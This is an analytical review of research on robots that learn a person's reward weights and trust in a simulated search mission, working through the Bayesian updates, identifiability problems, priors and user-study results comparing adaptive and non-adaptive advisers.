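The search mission needs much less computation because the health weight w is the only unknown. The response model also assumes that people compare only the expected rewards at the current site, so the robot does not have to solve a planning problem for each candidate weight. It can store its belief as a list of probabilities for, say, 101 weights between 0 and 1, and update the list after every choice.

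Let b(w) be the robot's belief before a site, t the person's trust, and a the recommended action. The softmax gives q_a(w), the probability that a person with health weight w would choose a after setting the advice aside. Bhat and Shi update the belief by Bayes' rule:

- If the person follows the advice, the new b(w) is proportional to (t + (1 − t) × q_a(w)) × b(w).
- If the person rejects the advice, the new b(w) is proportional to (1 − t) × (1 − q_a(w)) × b(w).

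The robot then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and uses the result as its prior for the next site. Its estimate of w is the mean of the belief.

Suppose the threat probability is 0.7, kappa is 1, and the health and time costs are both 10. The robot considers only three weights, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and starts with equal belief in each. It recommends entering without the armoured robot.

| Health weight | Would enter unprompted | Belief before | After following, trust 0.6 | After following, trust 0.9 | After rejecting |
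|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.333 | 0.418 | 0.351 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.332 | 0.359 |
| 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.333 | 0.256 | 0.317 | 0.636 |
| Mean | | 0.567 | 0.526 | 0.558 | 0.726 |

A rejection moves the mean from 0.567 to 0.726 at any level of trust below 1. The factor (1 − t) is the same for all three weights, so it cancels when the robot rescales its belief. In the model, someone who rejects advice has certainly set it aside and decided for themselves, which makes a rejection as informative as a choice made without any advice. (At a trust of exactly 1, the model rules out rejection altogether.)

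The robot learns less about a person's reward weights when the person follows its advice, because they may have deferred to it. The more the person trusts the robot, the more likely this is, and the less the robot should update its belief about the weights.

Suppose the person rejects the advice, and the next site has a threat probability of 0.3. The robot again recommends entering, which is the better action for someone with a weight of 0.726. If the person's trust is 0.6 and they follow the advice, the mean falls to 0.714. If they choose the armoured robot instead, the mean rises to 0.783.

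### The more the robot is trusted, the less it learns

High trust also makes rejections rare. The next table shows how much the robot can expect to learn at the first site, before it knows what the person will do. The last column gives the average reduction in the variance of its belief about the weight.

| Trust | Chance of rejection | Mean if the person follows | Mean if the person rejects | Average reduction in variance |
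|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.401 | 0.726 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.457 | 0.726 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.526 | 0.726 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.558 | 0.726 | 3% |

A robot learns about a person's reward weights much faster when the person distrusts it. This helps a robot that starts with the wrong weights, because its poor advice lowers trust and the person then rejects its advice often, which provides information about the person's weights. A robot that has earned trust with roughly suitable weights may keep them for the rest of the mission, because the person keeps following its advice.

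Rejecting advice is also much stronger evidence than following it. The rejection in the example favours a weight of 0.8 over a weight of 0.3 by about 132 to 1. At a trust of 0.6, the person would have to follow the advice at about ten similar sites to offset this. At a trust of 0.9, it would take 48 sites, more than the 40 in a mission in the user studies. If someone with a health weight of 0.3 rejected the advice once by pressing the wrong key, a trusted robot's estimate of that weight could stay wrong until the end of the mission. Including a small fixed chance of such slips in the response model would limit this error.

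### What the mean leaves out

Ramachandran and Amir give two reasons for using the posterior mean. First, it minimises the expected squared error of the estimate. Second, an agent uncertain about the rewards does best, on average, by following the optimal policy for the mean reward function. They prove the second result using the fact that the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards.

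The second reason applies only partly to the search mission. For given probabilities of the person's choices, the expected reward is linear in w, so the adaptive learner can use the mean when it adds up health and time losses. But it also uses the estimated weight to predict what the person will choose and whether they will count the advice as a success, and neither prediction is linear in w.

Under the example's initial belief, the mean weight of 0.567 gives a 41% chance that a person who ignores the advice will use the armoured robot. Averaging the predictions for the three weights gives 51%. Using the mean causes a more serious error in the performance indicator p. If the site turns out to hold a threat, people with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 count the advice to enter as a failure, while a person with a weight of 0.3 counts it as a success. A robot that uses the mean records a failure, although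 its belief gives a one in three chance that the person saw a success. Averaging over the belief would correct the predicted choices with almost no extra computation, but doing the same for p would turn the planning problem back into a POMDP.

### Rationality and the scale of rewards

The update also depends on kappa, which Bhat and colleagues set to 1 in their simulations. If the robot in the example assumed a kappa of 0.1, the rejection would move the mean only to 0.603, because a mostly random choice gives little information about the person's weight.

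Kappa cannot be estimated separately from the overall size of the costs, because only their product affects the human's choices. Fixing both costs at 10 is a convention that removes this ambiguity. Ramachandran and Amir likewise treat their coefficient as a fixed parameter, and note that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Even with the costs fixed, kappa can be confused with the health weight. Let d be the threat probability. When a person decides without advice, the log odds of using the armoured robot, meaning the logarithm of the chance of using it divided by the chance of entering, are

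10 × kappa × ((1 + d) × w − 1)

At a site where d is 0.7, this equals 3.6 both for a person with a weight of 0.8 and a kappa of 1 and for a person with a weight of 0.6 and a kappa of 18. Both would use the armoured robot 97% of the time, so their choices at such sites could not distinguish them, however many were observed. At a site where d is 0.3, the first person would use the armoured robot 60% of the time and the second almost never, so their choices there would easily distinguish them.

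In general, the log odds are a linear function of d, with a slope of 10 × kappa × w and an intercept of −10 × kappa × (1 − w). With enough choices at different threat probabilities, the robot could estimate the slope and intercept and solve for kappa and w. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) contains a more general result of this kind. If two agents share a reward function but face different dynamics or discount future rewards differently, their behaviour together can determine the rewards up to a constant, even when one agent's behaviour alone cannot.

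None of the Michigan papers estimates kappa from people's choices. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) shows how this could be done, but with the roles reversed, so that an artificial agent receives suggestions and must work out how rational the adviser is. The agent keeps a belief over five possible rationality coefficients, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and updates it with every suggestion. The table shows average scores on RockSample, a standard test problem in which the agent collects rock samples and then leaves the area.

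| What the agent assumes | Adviser's true coefficient is 1 | Adviser's true coefficient is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Coefficient of 1 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Coefficient of 5 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns the coefficient | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Overestimating the adviser's rationality hurt the agent's performance much more than underestimating it, and was even worse than ignoring the suggestions. The agent that learned the coefficient did almost as well as one given it from the start. These advisers were simulated and the agent was given the rewards, so its task was easier than learning kappa and w together. Learning both in the search mission would still take little computation, because a belief over 101 weights and five values of kappa has only 505 entries.

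Even when kappa is known, different reward functions can produce the same choice probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for agents that apply the softmax to long-term values, this happens if and only if the reward functions differ by potential shaping, the technique behind Guo and colleagues' trust bonus, and by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps its average the same. For example, at a site with a threat probability of 0.5, a loss of 8 when there is a threat has the same effect on choices as a certain loss of 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contains an earlier version of this result.

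Bhat and Shi avoid these ambiguities by assuming the form of the reward and the size of both costs. The method therefore assigns a health weight to anyone, even someone who cares little about a first injury but a great deal about a fifth.

### Weights that lead to the same choices

With equal costs, a person prefers to use the armoured robot when their health weight is above 1/(1 + d), a threshold that falls from 1 to 0.5 as the threat probability d rises from 0 to 1. Anyone with a weight below 0.5 therefore prefers to enter without it at every site, and we can distinguish between such people from their choices only because they sometimes act against their own preference. At a site where d is 0.95, a person deciding without advice uses the armoured robot about 10% of the time if their weight is 0.4, and about 0.03% of the time if it is 0.1.

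Suppose the robot starts with a uniform belief about a person's weight between 0 and 1, and the person enters without advice at 20 sites where d is 0.9. The estimated weight is then about 0.18. A person with a weight of 0.1 would make all 20 of these choices 99% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0.3 would do so 76% of the time.

The error does no harm in the current mission, because the same advice suits both people. It would matter if the robot used the same estimate in a mission where injuries carried three times the penalty. At a site with a threat probability of 0.9, the person with a weight of 0.3 would be better off using the armoured robot, but a robot that had estimated the weight at 0.18 would recommend entering without it.

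For weights above 0.5, the useful evidence comes from sites whose threshold is close to the person's weight. In the simulations, the drone's readings cluster around 0.1 and 0.9, which correspond to thresholds of 0.91 and 0.53. A perfectly rational person with any weight between those thresholds would enter at a reading of 0.1 and use the armoured robot at a reading of 0.9. Telling a weight of 0.6 from a weight of 0.8 therefore requires either an occasional reading in the middle of the range or some inconsistency in the person's choices. With kappa at 1, this inconsistency is quite informative. At a reading of 0.1, a person with a weight of 0.8 would use the armoured robot 23% of the time, compared with 3% for a person with a weight of 0.6.

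### Trust or agreement?

A person who keeps following advice may trust the robot or may want the same things. Suppose the robot recommends entering at sites with a threat probability of 0.7. Someone with trust of 0.9 and a health weight of 0.8 would follow the advice 90% of the time, although they would rather use the armoured robot. Someone with trust of 0.2 and a health weight of 0.3 would follow it 99% of the time because they want to enter anyway. The two people's behaviour would look much the same over many sites, although their health weights are very different.

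Changing the advice separates them at once. If the robot recommended the armoured robot instead, the first person would use it more than 99% of the time and the second about 21% of the time. More generally, let A be the probability that a person enters when advised to enter, and B the probability that they enter when advised not to. Under the bounded rationality disuse model, trust is

t = A − B

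and the probability that the person would enter after setting the advice aside is B/(1 − A + B). Choices alone can therefore settle the question if the robot gives different advice at comparable sites. An optimising robot rarely does so, because the same threat probability usually leads it to the same recommendation.

The Michigan studies avoid this problem by using the trust ratings that participants give after every site. With a separate estimate of t, the robot can decide how much of the person's compliance to attribute to trust. In the example with three weights, when the person follows the advice, the mean moves to 0.457 if the robot estimates trust at 0.2, but only to 0.558 if it estimates trust at 0.9. An error in the trust estimate affects only what the robot infers from compliance, because rejections have the same effect at any level of trust.

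Trust ratings help only if they match the probability that the person defers to the robot. Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. If a person rates their trust at 0.9 but ignores the advice, the robot largely discounts the choices that match its recommendation and counts those that don't in full. This biases the estimate towards weights that would explain disagreement with the robot. In the example, a group with equal numbers of people at each of the three weights would have an average estimate of 0.644 after one site, although their true average is 0.567. The bias reverses when the robot recommends using the armoured robot, so it partly cancels out if the robot gives both kinds of advice.

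### Estimating trust and the person's own judgement together

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, in *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, propose a method that does not need ratings. People play Mastermind, in which they try to find a secret colour code in as few turns as possible, and a robot suggests guesses that they can accept or reject. The robot cannot directly observe the player's trust or their ability to solve the game alone, so it keeps a joint belief over both. It updates this belief from the player's decisions and their outcomes, and uses it to decide when to offer help or an explanation.

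In this model, ability determines what the person would do without the robot, as the health weight does in the search mission. The model has no variable for how a player weighs competing goals, although Natarajan and colleagues describe their aim as inferring trust and preferences. Chen and colleagues solve an easier version of the problem, in which everyone knows the rewards and only trust is hidden.

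A joint belief in the search mission would assign a probability to each pair of trust and health weight. Pairs with high trust, and pairs whose weight favours the recommended action, would become more likely when the human follows advice and less likely when the human rejects it. The Michigan update treats trust t as known, so the factor (1 − t) cancels and the update discards the evidence that a rejection gives about trust.

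A joint belief represents the ambiguity between trust and agreement, but cannot resolve it without suitable data. In Natarajan and colleagues' first study, 36 people recruited online each played one round without help, one with suggestions, and one with suggestions and explanations. Choices in the round without help depend only on ability and the difficulty of the game, so they give the model separate evidence about ability. A robot in the search mission could similarly stay silent at a few sites. Each silent site would be as informative as the top row of the trust table, where one choice removes 62% of the variance on average.

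The preliminary results concern which explanations help people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones, so they do not test the joint inference. A user study in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) provides some evidence for the general approach. People rated a robot that adapted to them by Bayesian inference higher on trust and on their willingness to comply than one that followed a heuristic, but not significantly higher on likeability. These ratings support adaptation but do not show that the robot estimated people correctly.

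### Where the prior comes from

Under a uniform prior, a health weight of 0.1 is as likely as one of 0.9. This is a poor guess for a mission in which most people care more about injury than delay. Bhat and colleagues used a uniform prior in their 2023 study of 12 engineering students, and suggested a prior based on data as a next step.

Bhat and Shi then built such a prior by running the estimator on the data from the 2022 experiment, starting from a uniform prior. This produced an "average" distribution, skewed towards saving health, to represent the general population. They used it as the prior in the first of their two experiments and went back to a uniform prior in the second.

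An informed prior like this makes the robot's early estimates better for typical people and worse for unusual ones. Suppose the robot in the example began with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, a mean of 0.69. At a threat probability of 0.7, it would recommend the armoured robot. If the person entered anyway, the mean would fall to 0.49, so a single rejection could undo much of the prior's influence. But an unusual person who trusted the robot would rarely reject its advice, so the correction could take a long time.

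Bhat and Shi consider their prior accurate because the earlier data came from the same testbed and the same participant population. However, deploying the armoured robot took about 10 seconds in 2022 and about 15 seconds in the later experiments. If a delay matters to people in proportion to its length, and the estimator assigns the same penalty to both delays, a person with a health weight of 0.8 in the old mission would behave in the new one as if the weight were 0.73.

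The information available to participants also changed. In 2022, Bhat and colleagues told people to base their choices on the recommendation and their experience so far. After feedback from those participants, the group redesigned the screen to show the drone's threat probability and the estimated search times, so that people could more easily make their own decisions. The softmax assumes that people know the threat probability. If the 2022 participants had a less precise idea of it, some of their estimated preference for safety may have been a response to uncertainty.

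### Checking the learned weights

Before each mission in the later studies, participants moved a slider between saving health and saving time to show how important each was to them. None of the Michigan papers reports a direct comparison between these stated weights and the weights the robot learned. Bhat and Shi use the stated weights only to calculate the team's performance score.

Such a comparison would need care because the slider has no fixed units. In the model, a health weight of 0.8 reflects a comparison of 5 points of health with 15 seconds of delay, but someone who sets the slider at 80% health may not have made that comparison. A more reasonable check would be whether people who state a stronger preference for health also have higher learned health weights. The stated preference could also give the robot a personal prior before the first site, without any data from earlier participants.

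In simulations by Bhat and colleagues in 2024, the adaptive robot learned the simulated people's preferences well enough to maintain their trust, but those people made their choices using the same response model that the robot used to interpret them. The simulations therefore show only that the estimator works when its assumptions are true. A stronger test with real data would estimate a person's weight from the first half of a mission, use it to predict their choices in the second half, and compare those predictions with ones based on the population average. If the personal weight predicted no better, learning it would have little practical value in this mission.

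### Changing preferences, more goals and more actions

The estimator treats the health weight as constant, so a choice at the first site counts as much as an equally informative choice at the last. But preferences may change during a mission. According to the University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), people may take more risks when little time remains, and Bhat next aims to remove the assumption of constant preferences.

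Asmar and Kochenderfer address the same problem with advisers by allowing a small chance at every step that the hidden quantity has changed. With a 5% chance of change in the three-weight example, the probability of a weight of 0.3 after the first rejection would rise from 0.5% to 2.9% before the next site. Later choices could then raise that probability more quickly. However, the estimate would be less certain for people whose preferences stay the same. In their RockSample test with an adviser of constant quality and a coefficient of 1, the score fell only from 23.6 to 23.3.

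Bhat and Shi say that their formulation extends easily to more than two goals but would then need more computation. If the weights add up to 1 and lie on a grid with steps of 0.01, two weights have 101 possible combinations, three have 5,151, four have 176,851 and five have about 4.6 million. Sampling methods like Ramachandran and Amir's avoid listing every combination, so computation isn't necessarily the main limit.

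The data could be a bigger problem, because a mission provides only 40 choices, many of which reveal little if the person trusts the robot. The goals also have to conflict in different ways at different sites. Suppose the team also wanted to save the armoured robot's battery, and every deployment took the same time and used the same charge. The delay and battery use would always occur together, so choices could show only how much a person disliked the two combined.

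The reward-weight update would be easy to extend to more actions. The softmax would include one term per action, and the factor (1 − t) would still cancel after a rejection. A rejection could become more informative, because it would show which of several alternatives the person preferred. However, the robot would still need an estimate of trust to interpret compliance, and the trust update is hard to extend.

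## What happens when the robot adopts the human's weights

A robot that has estimated a person's health weight can use the estimate to judge its past advice as that person would and to predict their next choice. It can also choose its advice by the person's weights instead of its own. Bhat and Shi compared three robots that use the estimate to different degrees.

| Strategy | Weights for judging past advice and updating trust | Weights for predicting the person's choice | Weights for choosing advice |
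|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Non-adaptive learner | Learned | Learned | Its own |
| Adaptive learner | Learned | Learned | Learned |

If the adaptive learner does better than the non-learner, the reason could be its knowledge of the person or its change of goals. The non-adaptive learner helps separate these explanations because it has the knowledge but keeps its own goals.

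### Simulated pairs

Bhat and colleagues (2024) first simulated pairs in which the person and the robot each kept a fixed health weight. They took each simulated person's trust parameters from the participants in the 2022 experiment, and the robot had to estimate these parameters during the mission. They recorded trust at the end of the mission for many combinations of weights, in one town with a threat probability of 0.3 and another with 0.7.

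Final trust fell into four regions. It could become very low when a cautious person worked with a risk-taking robot, or when a risk-taking person worked with a cautious robot. Both mismatches lowered trust more in the dangerous town.

The trust model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose the health and time costs are equal, the drone's readings are accurate, and the robot always recommends the action with the higher expected reward under its own weights. The table shows how often the robot's advice looks right to the person afterwards.

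| Person's weight | Robot's weight | What the robot recommends | Looks right at threat rate 0.3 | Looks right at threat rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Armoured robot when the drone's reading is high | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always enter | 70% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Armoured robot when the drone's reading is high | About 70% | About 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Always enter | Always | Always |

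In a low-risk town, most sites are empty, so even a reckless robot looks competent to a cautious person. Bhat and colleagues conclude that alignment is necessary for trust only when the risk is high.

This conclusion doesn't apply to the quality of the advice. In the quiet town, a person with a weight of 0.7 who always follows the reckless robot loses 2.1 points per site on average, compared with about 0.9 if they followed the aligned robot. The person has good reason to want a different robot, but their level of trust barely reflects this.

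Alignment can also fail to produce trust, as it did in the simulated pairs where both sides were extremely cautious. If both weights were 0.98, for example, the robot would recommend using the armoured robot at any threat probability above 0.02. In the quiet town, that advice would look wrong at about 70% of sites.

Bhat and colleagues next compared an adaptive robot, which started with a uniform belief about the person's weight, with a robot whose weight stayed at 0.5. People with weights below 0.5 trusted the two robots similarly, since both gave advice that suited someone who preferred to take the risk. With people above 0.5, the fixed robot kept recommending entry and lost their trust, while the adaptive robot learned their preference and kept their trust. This difference in trust grew with the threat level.

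A fixed weight of 0.5 is a weak baseline for cautious people because it doesn't favor recommending protection. A robot fixed at 0.7 would have suited most of them without learning anything, though it would have done badly with people whose weights were below 0.5. The simulation shows that adaptation can work for both groups, but it doesn't show how much adaptation helps a group whose weights are mostly on the same side of 0.5.

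### The user studies

The first user study, which Bhat and colleagues published in 2023, had 12 participants. Each completed three missions of 40 sites, one mission with each robot, and a Latin square balanced the order of the robots. After each mission, participants filled in Muir's trust questionnaire, which has nine questions with answers from 0 to 100.

Participants gave the adaptive learner higher scores on this questionnaire than the non-learner (p = 0.001) or the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.014). They also followed its recommendations more often than those of either other robot. Average trust ratings during the mission were significantly higher for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner (p = 0.044), but not significantly higher than for the non-adaptive learner. Bhat and colleagues conclude that adaptation improved both trust and performance, although their results cover only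 trust and agreement.

Bhat and Shi reported two larger experiments with the same design. The 30 participants in the first worked with robots that started from the informed prior, and the 24 in the second with robots that started from the uniform prior. Participants had 25 minutes for each mission and did not know which strategy the robot was using. The experimenters measured workload with five scales from a standard NASA questionnaire, leaving out physical demand. They calculated team performance as a weighted sum of the percentages of health and time remaining, using the weights each participant had stated before the mission.

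The table gives the averages, with the non-learner, the non-adaptive learner and the adaptive learner in that order.

| Measure | Informed prior, 30 people | Uniform prior, 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.42, 0.45, 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site, 0 to 1 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.76 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.64 |
| Muir's questionnaire, 0 to 100 | 74.2, 71.1, 68.3 | 34.5, 35.0, 60.6 |
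| Agreements, out of 40 | 36.0, 35.3, 36.0 | 28.2, 28.7, 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot, 1 to 7 | 4.34, 4.10, 3.70 | 2.16, 2.38, 3.58 |
| Workload | 36.9, 34.5, 39.0 | 38.2, 39.8, 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5, 60.3, 55.8 | 45.9, 49.1, 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, the three robots differed significantly on every measure except team performance. Participants trusted the adaptive learner more than the other two, agreed with it more often and were more willing to rely on it. They also felt less frustrated and believed they had performed better.

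Almost all of this benefit came from adopting the person's weights. With the non-adaptive learner, which estimated those weights but kept pursuing its own goals, average trust was only 0.03 higher than with the non-learner, and there were only 0.5 more agreements. With the adaptive learner, average trust was a further 0.20 higher, and there were 7 more agreements.

Some participants still had little trust in the adaptive learner after the last site. Final trust had a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.16 in the first experiment. Average final trust was also lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.76, even though participants agreed with the adaptive learner about equally often in both experiments. Poor early advice may have had a lasting effect on trust, or the second group may have been less trusting to begin with.

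With the informed prior, the only significant difference was in intention to rely, which was lower for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive learner less predictable. The difference could also be due to chance, since seven independent measures tested at the 5% level would have a 30% probability of at least one false positive. But the adaptive learner also had the lowest averages on Muir's questionnaire and team performance, so it may really have been slightly worse. A robot that starts with a good estimate can make that estimate worse by learning from a few inconsistent choices.

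### Learning, or escape from a poor default?

The value of adaptation in these experiments depends on the fixed robots' reward weights, which Bhat and Shi do not give as numbers. In the 2023 study, Bhat and colleagues used the uniform prior to set both the fixed robots' weights and the learner's starting belief. The mean of that prior is 0.5, the value they used for the fixed robot in the 2024 simulations. In the experiment with the informed prior, all three robots performed alike, which Bhat and Shi attribute to the adaptive learner having little room to improve its alignment. That explains the result only if the fixed robots' weights were also close to the participants' own.

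Compared with the other experiment, the one with the uniform prior therefore probably gave the learner less information at the start and the fixed robots worse goals. If their weight was 0.5 and the penalties were equal, as in the simulations, the non-learner would have recommended entering at every site. A cautious person would have found this advice right only at the 17 empty sites, or 42.5% of the time. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.42. The close match may be partly luck, because trust also depends on people's initial trust and how strongly they react, but it suggests that participants were rating a robot whose advice often didn't fit the situation.

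The second experiment therefore shows that learning can make up for a poor default, but not that it is better than a well-chosen one. The non-learner with the informed prior earned more trust (0.73) than the adaptive learner with the uniform prior (0.65), although different people rated them. A direct test would have the same participants rate both a robot fixed at the population average and an adaptive robot that starts from a uniform prior.

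The two experiments had different participants, so any claim about the effect of the prior also rests on comparing two groups. The adaptive learner's advantage over the non-learner in average trust was 0.23 in one experiment and −0.01 in the other. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, which would be about three and a half standard errors even if a person's ratings of the two robots were unrelated. But Bhat and Shi did not randomly assign people to the experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

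Having each person work with all three robots makes the comparison more precise, but it can create contrast effects. Someone who has just worked through 40 sites with a robot that gives poor advice may be especially pleased with one that gives better advice. Balancing the order spreads these effects across the robots but doesn't remove them. Using only each participant's first mission would avoid the problem but leave just eight people per robot in the second experiment.

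All the participants were students at the University of Michigan. Bhat and Shi point out that an average prior is unusually accurate for such a homogeneous group. They expect personal alignment to matter more in a more varied population, where an average prior could fit many individuals badly. Their finding that adaptation helps only without an informed prior may therefore hold only when people are much alike. The existing data could be used to examine this by looking separately at participants whose stated preferences were far from the average.

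These publications contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. The user study in the 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues has the same 24 participants and averages as Bhat and Shi's second experiment. The 12 participants from 2023 may also be among those 24, because Bhat and colleagues wrote that they were still collecting data. The evidence from people therefore comes from between 54 and 66 participants.

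Bhat's own list of *Publications* includes no direct replication and only one follow-up, *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an online study to learn how people's reward weights depend on the current state of the mission, then simulated one robot with these changing weights and another with constant weights. The robot with changing weights achieved better trust and team performance, especially when the mission passed through a wider range of states. The researchers chose risk levels that would bring out a difference between the robots, so the result shows that changing weights can matter, but not how often they would in an ordinary mission.

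Work outside this group gives the general idea some support. Bhat and colleagues cite a study by Natarajan and colleagues in which people trusted self-driving vehicles more when the vehicles continuously matched their driving style to the user's changing preferences. But such experiments are still scarce. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found only two studies in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment.

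### Why trust rose and performance did not

The larger experiments support the claim that trust improves when a robot adapts to the human's strategy. Neither found a significant difference in team performance, although the University of Michigan announced them as the first demonstration that both improve. Average team performance was highest with the adaptive learner when the robot started with a uniform prior, and with the non-learner when it started with an informed prior.

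The experiment could have missed a real benefit. With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner's average score was 5.7 points higher than the non-learner's, about a third of a standard deviation. If a participant's scores in two missions have a correlation of 0.5, an experiment with 24 people has about a one in three chance of detecting a true difference of that size. An 80% chance would require about 75 people.

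Bhat and colleagues attribute the similar scores to participants making similar choices with every robot. The adaptive learner came to recommend what participants were already inclined to do, which would raise agreement and make the mission less frustrating without changing its outcome.

Counting how often participants used the armoured robot would test this explanation. If the non-learner always recommended entering, the 28 agreements mean that participants working with it used the armoured robot at only about 12 sites. If participants used it about as often with the adaptive learner, the advice changed little. If they used it at closer to 23 sites, the number with threats, that would suggest good advice had led them to protect themselves more often. But then we would expect many fewer injuries and probably a much larger gain in performance than 5.7 points.

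The performance score also weights injury and delay differently from the simulated planner. Each deployment of the armoured robot used about 1% of the 25 minutes. If players started with 100 points of health, an injury cost 5% of it. For someone who gave equal weight to health and time, deploying the armoured robot would then improve the expected score whenever the threat probability was above 0.2. The simulation penalises injury and delay equally, so a robot with the same weights would never favour deploying it. A robot that had learned someone's weights perfectly could therefore still give advice that lowered their score.

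Participants could probably have scored much higher. Someone who used the armoured robot at every site would keep all their health and, if they finished in time, score at least 100 times their stated health weight. If the average stated weight was above 0.62, this policy would have beaten the highest average score in either experiment. An average above 0.62 is plausible, because Bhat and Shi expected most people to care more about health than time.

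The score depends on the weights participants stated before each mission, so it can change even when their play does not. A mission that ends with 40% of health and 60% of time remaining earns 44 points at a stated health weight of 0.8 and 52 points at 0.4. Participants who moved the slider between missions added variation to their scores that was unrelated to the robot.

Trust can improve performance when it changes what people do. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task, people who trusted the robot arm intervened less, which raised the team's score. In the search mission, by contrast, the person saw the drone's threat reading before deciding. The main extra information the robot had was the threat probabilities at later sites, which helped little with the current choice. Hiding the drone's reading from participants would make them depend more on the robot and would show whether greater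 trust improves results.

Adaptation can also affect performance more directly when the agent carries out part of the task itself. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, simulated an agent that had to coordinate with a partner whose attitude to risk it did not know. Teams did better when the agent inferred that attitude than when it assumed the partner was rational. A wrong prediction in such a task can lead the agent to choose an action that doesn't fit its partner's, whereas an adviser's wrong prediction may do no harm if the person ignores the advice.

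Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, similarly found higher trust without significantly better performance in a pilot study with a social robot. Participants solved puzzles with one of two versions of the robot. The responsive version offered help and encouragement when it detected difficulty or frustration, while the neutral version mostly waited for people to ask. Among the 24 people whose conversations with the robot worked well enough to analyse, average trust on a 100-point scale was 67 for the responsive version and 39 for the neutral one. Task accuracy was 66% and 60%, respectively.

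The responsive robot adapted to mood and conversation, not to reward weights, and also spoke more warmly, so this was not a replication of the Michigan result. It does show that people can come to trust an attentive robot without getting measurably better results from it. However, the estimate of the trust advantage is uncertain. When Heron and Lau included five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed, the advantage on a second trust scale fell from about 13 points to 7, with a credible interval that included zero.

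Even if performance doesn't improve, more trust is worth having if the mission becomes less tiring. Average workload fell from 38.2 with the non-learner to 31.1 with the adaptive learner. But trust that a robot gains by agreeing with people is a poor guide to its competence. A person who trusts a robot because it shares their preferences might follow it just as readily when its threat estimate is wrong.

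### Whose weights should the robot use?

Scoring each mission by the participant's own weights should have favoured the robot that adopted them. A commander who cared more about time might have judged the same missions differently. Suppose the soldier gives health a weight of 0.9 and the commander gives it 0.6, with the remaining weight on time. The unweighted losses for injury and delay are both 10, and the probability of a threat at a site is 0.3. By the soldier's weights, the expected loss is 1.0 for using the armoured robot and 2.7 for entering without it. By the commander's, the losses are 4.0 and 1.8. A robot that adopts the soldier's weights will therefore recommend using the armoured robot, which the commander considers the worse action.

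At this site, the response model gives the commander little reason to accept this for the sake of a more cooperative soldier. With kappa at 1 and a trust of 0.33, the soldier would follow advice to enter about 43% of the time, for an average loss of 3.0 by the commander's weights. If the robot had earned a trust of 0.65 by adopting the soldier's weights, and therefore recommended the armoured robot, the average loss by the same weights would be 3.9. The higher trust would help the commander only if the robot then stopped using the soldier's weights, which would mean using the soldier's trust against the preferences the robot had adopted to earn it.

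Bhat and colleagues doubt that full alignment is always best, especially with an extremely cautious person, because it could reduce both performance and trust. They suggest looking for a middle ground. In their trust model with equal costs, a robot with a health weight of 0.67 recommends the armoured robot exactly when a threat is more likely than not. For anyone with a weight above 0.5, no other policy based on the threat probability is more likely to give a recommendation that looks right afterwards.

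At a site with a threat probability of 0.4, this robot recommends entering, and the advice will look right 60% of the time. But for a cautious person with a weight of 0.9, the expected loss is 3.6 from entering and 1.0 from using the armoured robot, so the compromise gains trust by giving this person advice that is worse by their own standards.

A compromise is easier to justify when it accounts for other people's interests. The University of Michigan gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's pain against the speed of recovery. The patient bears both the pain and any delay in recovery, which is a strong reason to use the patient's weights. In a search mission, a delay might also endanger people in the town or other team members, and the soldier's choices do not necessarily show how much weight those people would want the robot to give to time.

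## What the framework assumes about the human

The robot predicts people's reactions with the same simple model, whichever weights it uses to choose its advice. The table lists the model's assumptions.

| Assumption | In the search mission | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response rule | One formula links advice, trust and rewards to choices at every site | Stops listening to the robot halfway through |
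| No reasoning about the robot | The person does not work out the robot's aims or try to influence what it learns | Rejects advice to show the robot that safety matters |
| Stable weights | The health weight is the same at the first site and the last | Takes more risks as time runs out |
| Known kappa | The robot knows how consistently the person picks the better action | Chooses carelessly when tired |
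| Single-step choice | The person compares expected rewards at the current site only | Saves health for a dangerous street later on |
| One-dimensional trust, moved only by performance | One number, which changes only when advice succeeds or fails | Trusts the robot's sensors but not its priorities |

Assuming that people consider only the current step is fairly safe in the simulated mission. What a person does at one site does not affect the threats or penalties at the next, so looking ahead would not change their decision. Looking ahead matters once health or time can run out, or once the person realises that their choices affect the robot's later advice.

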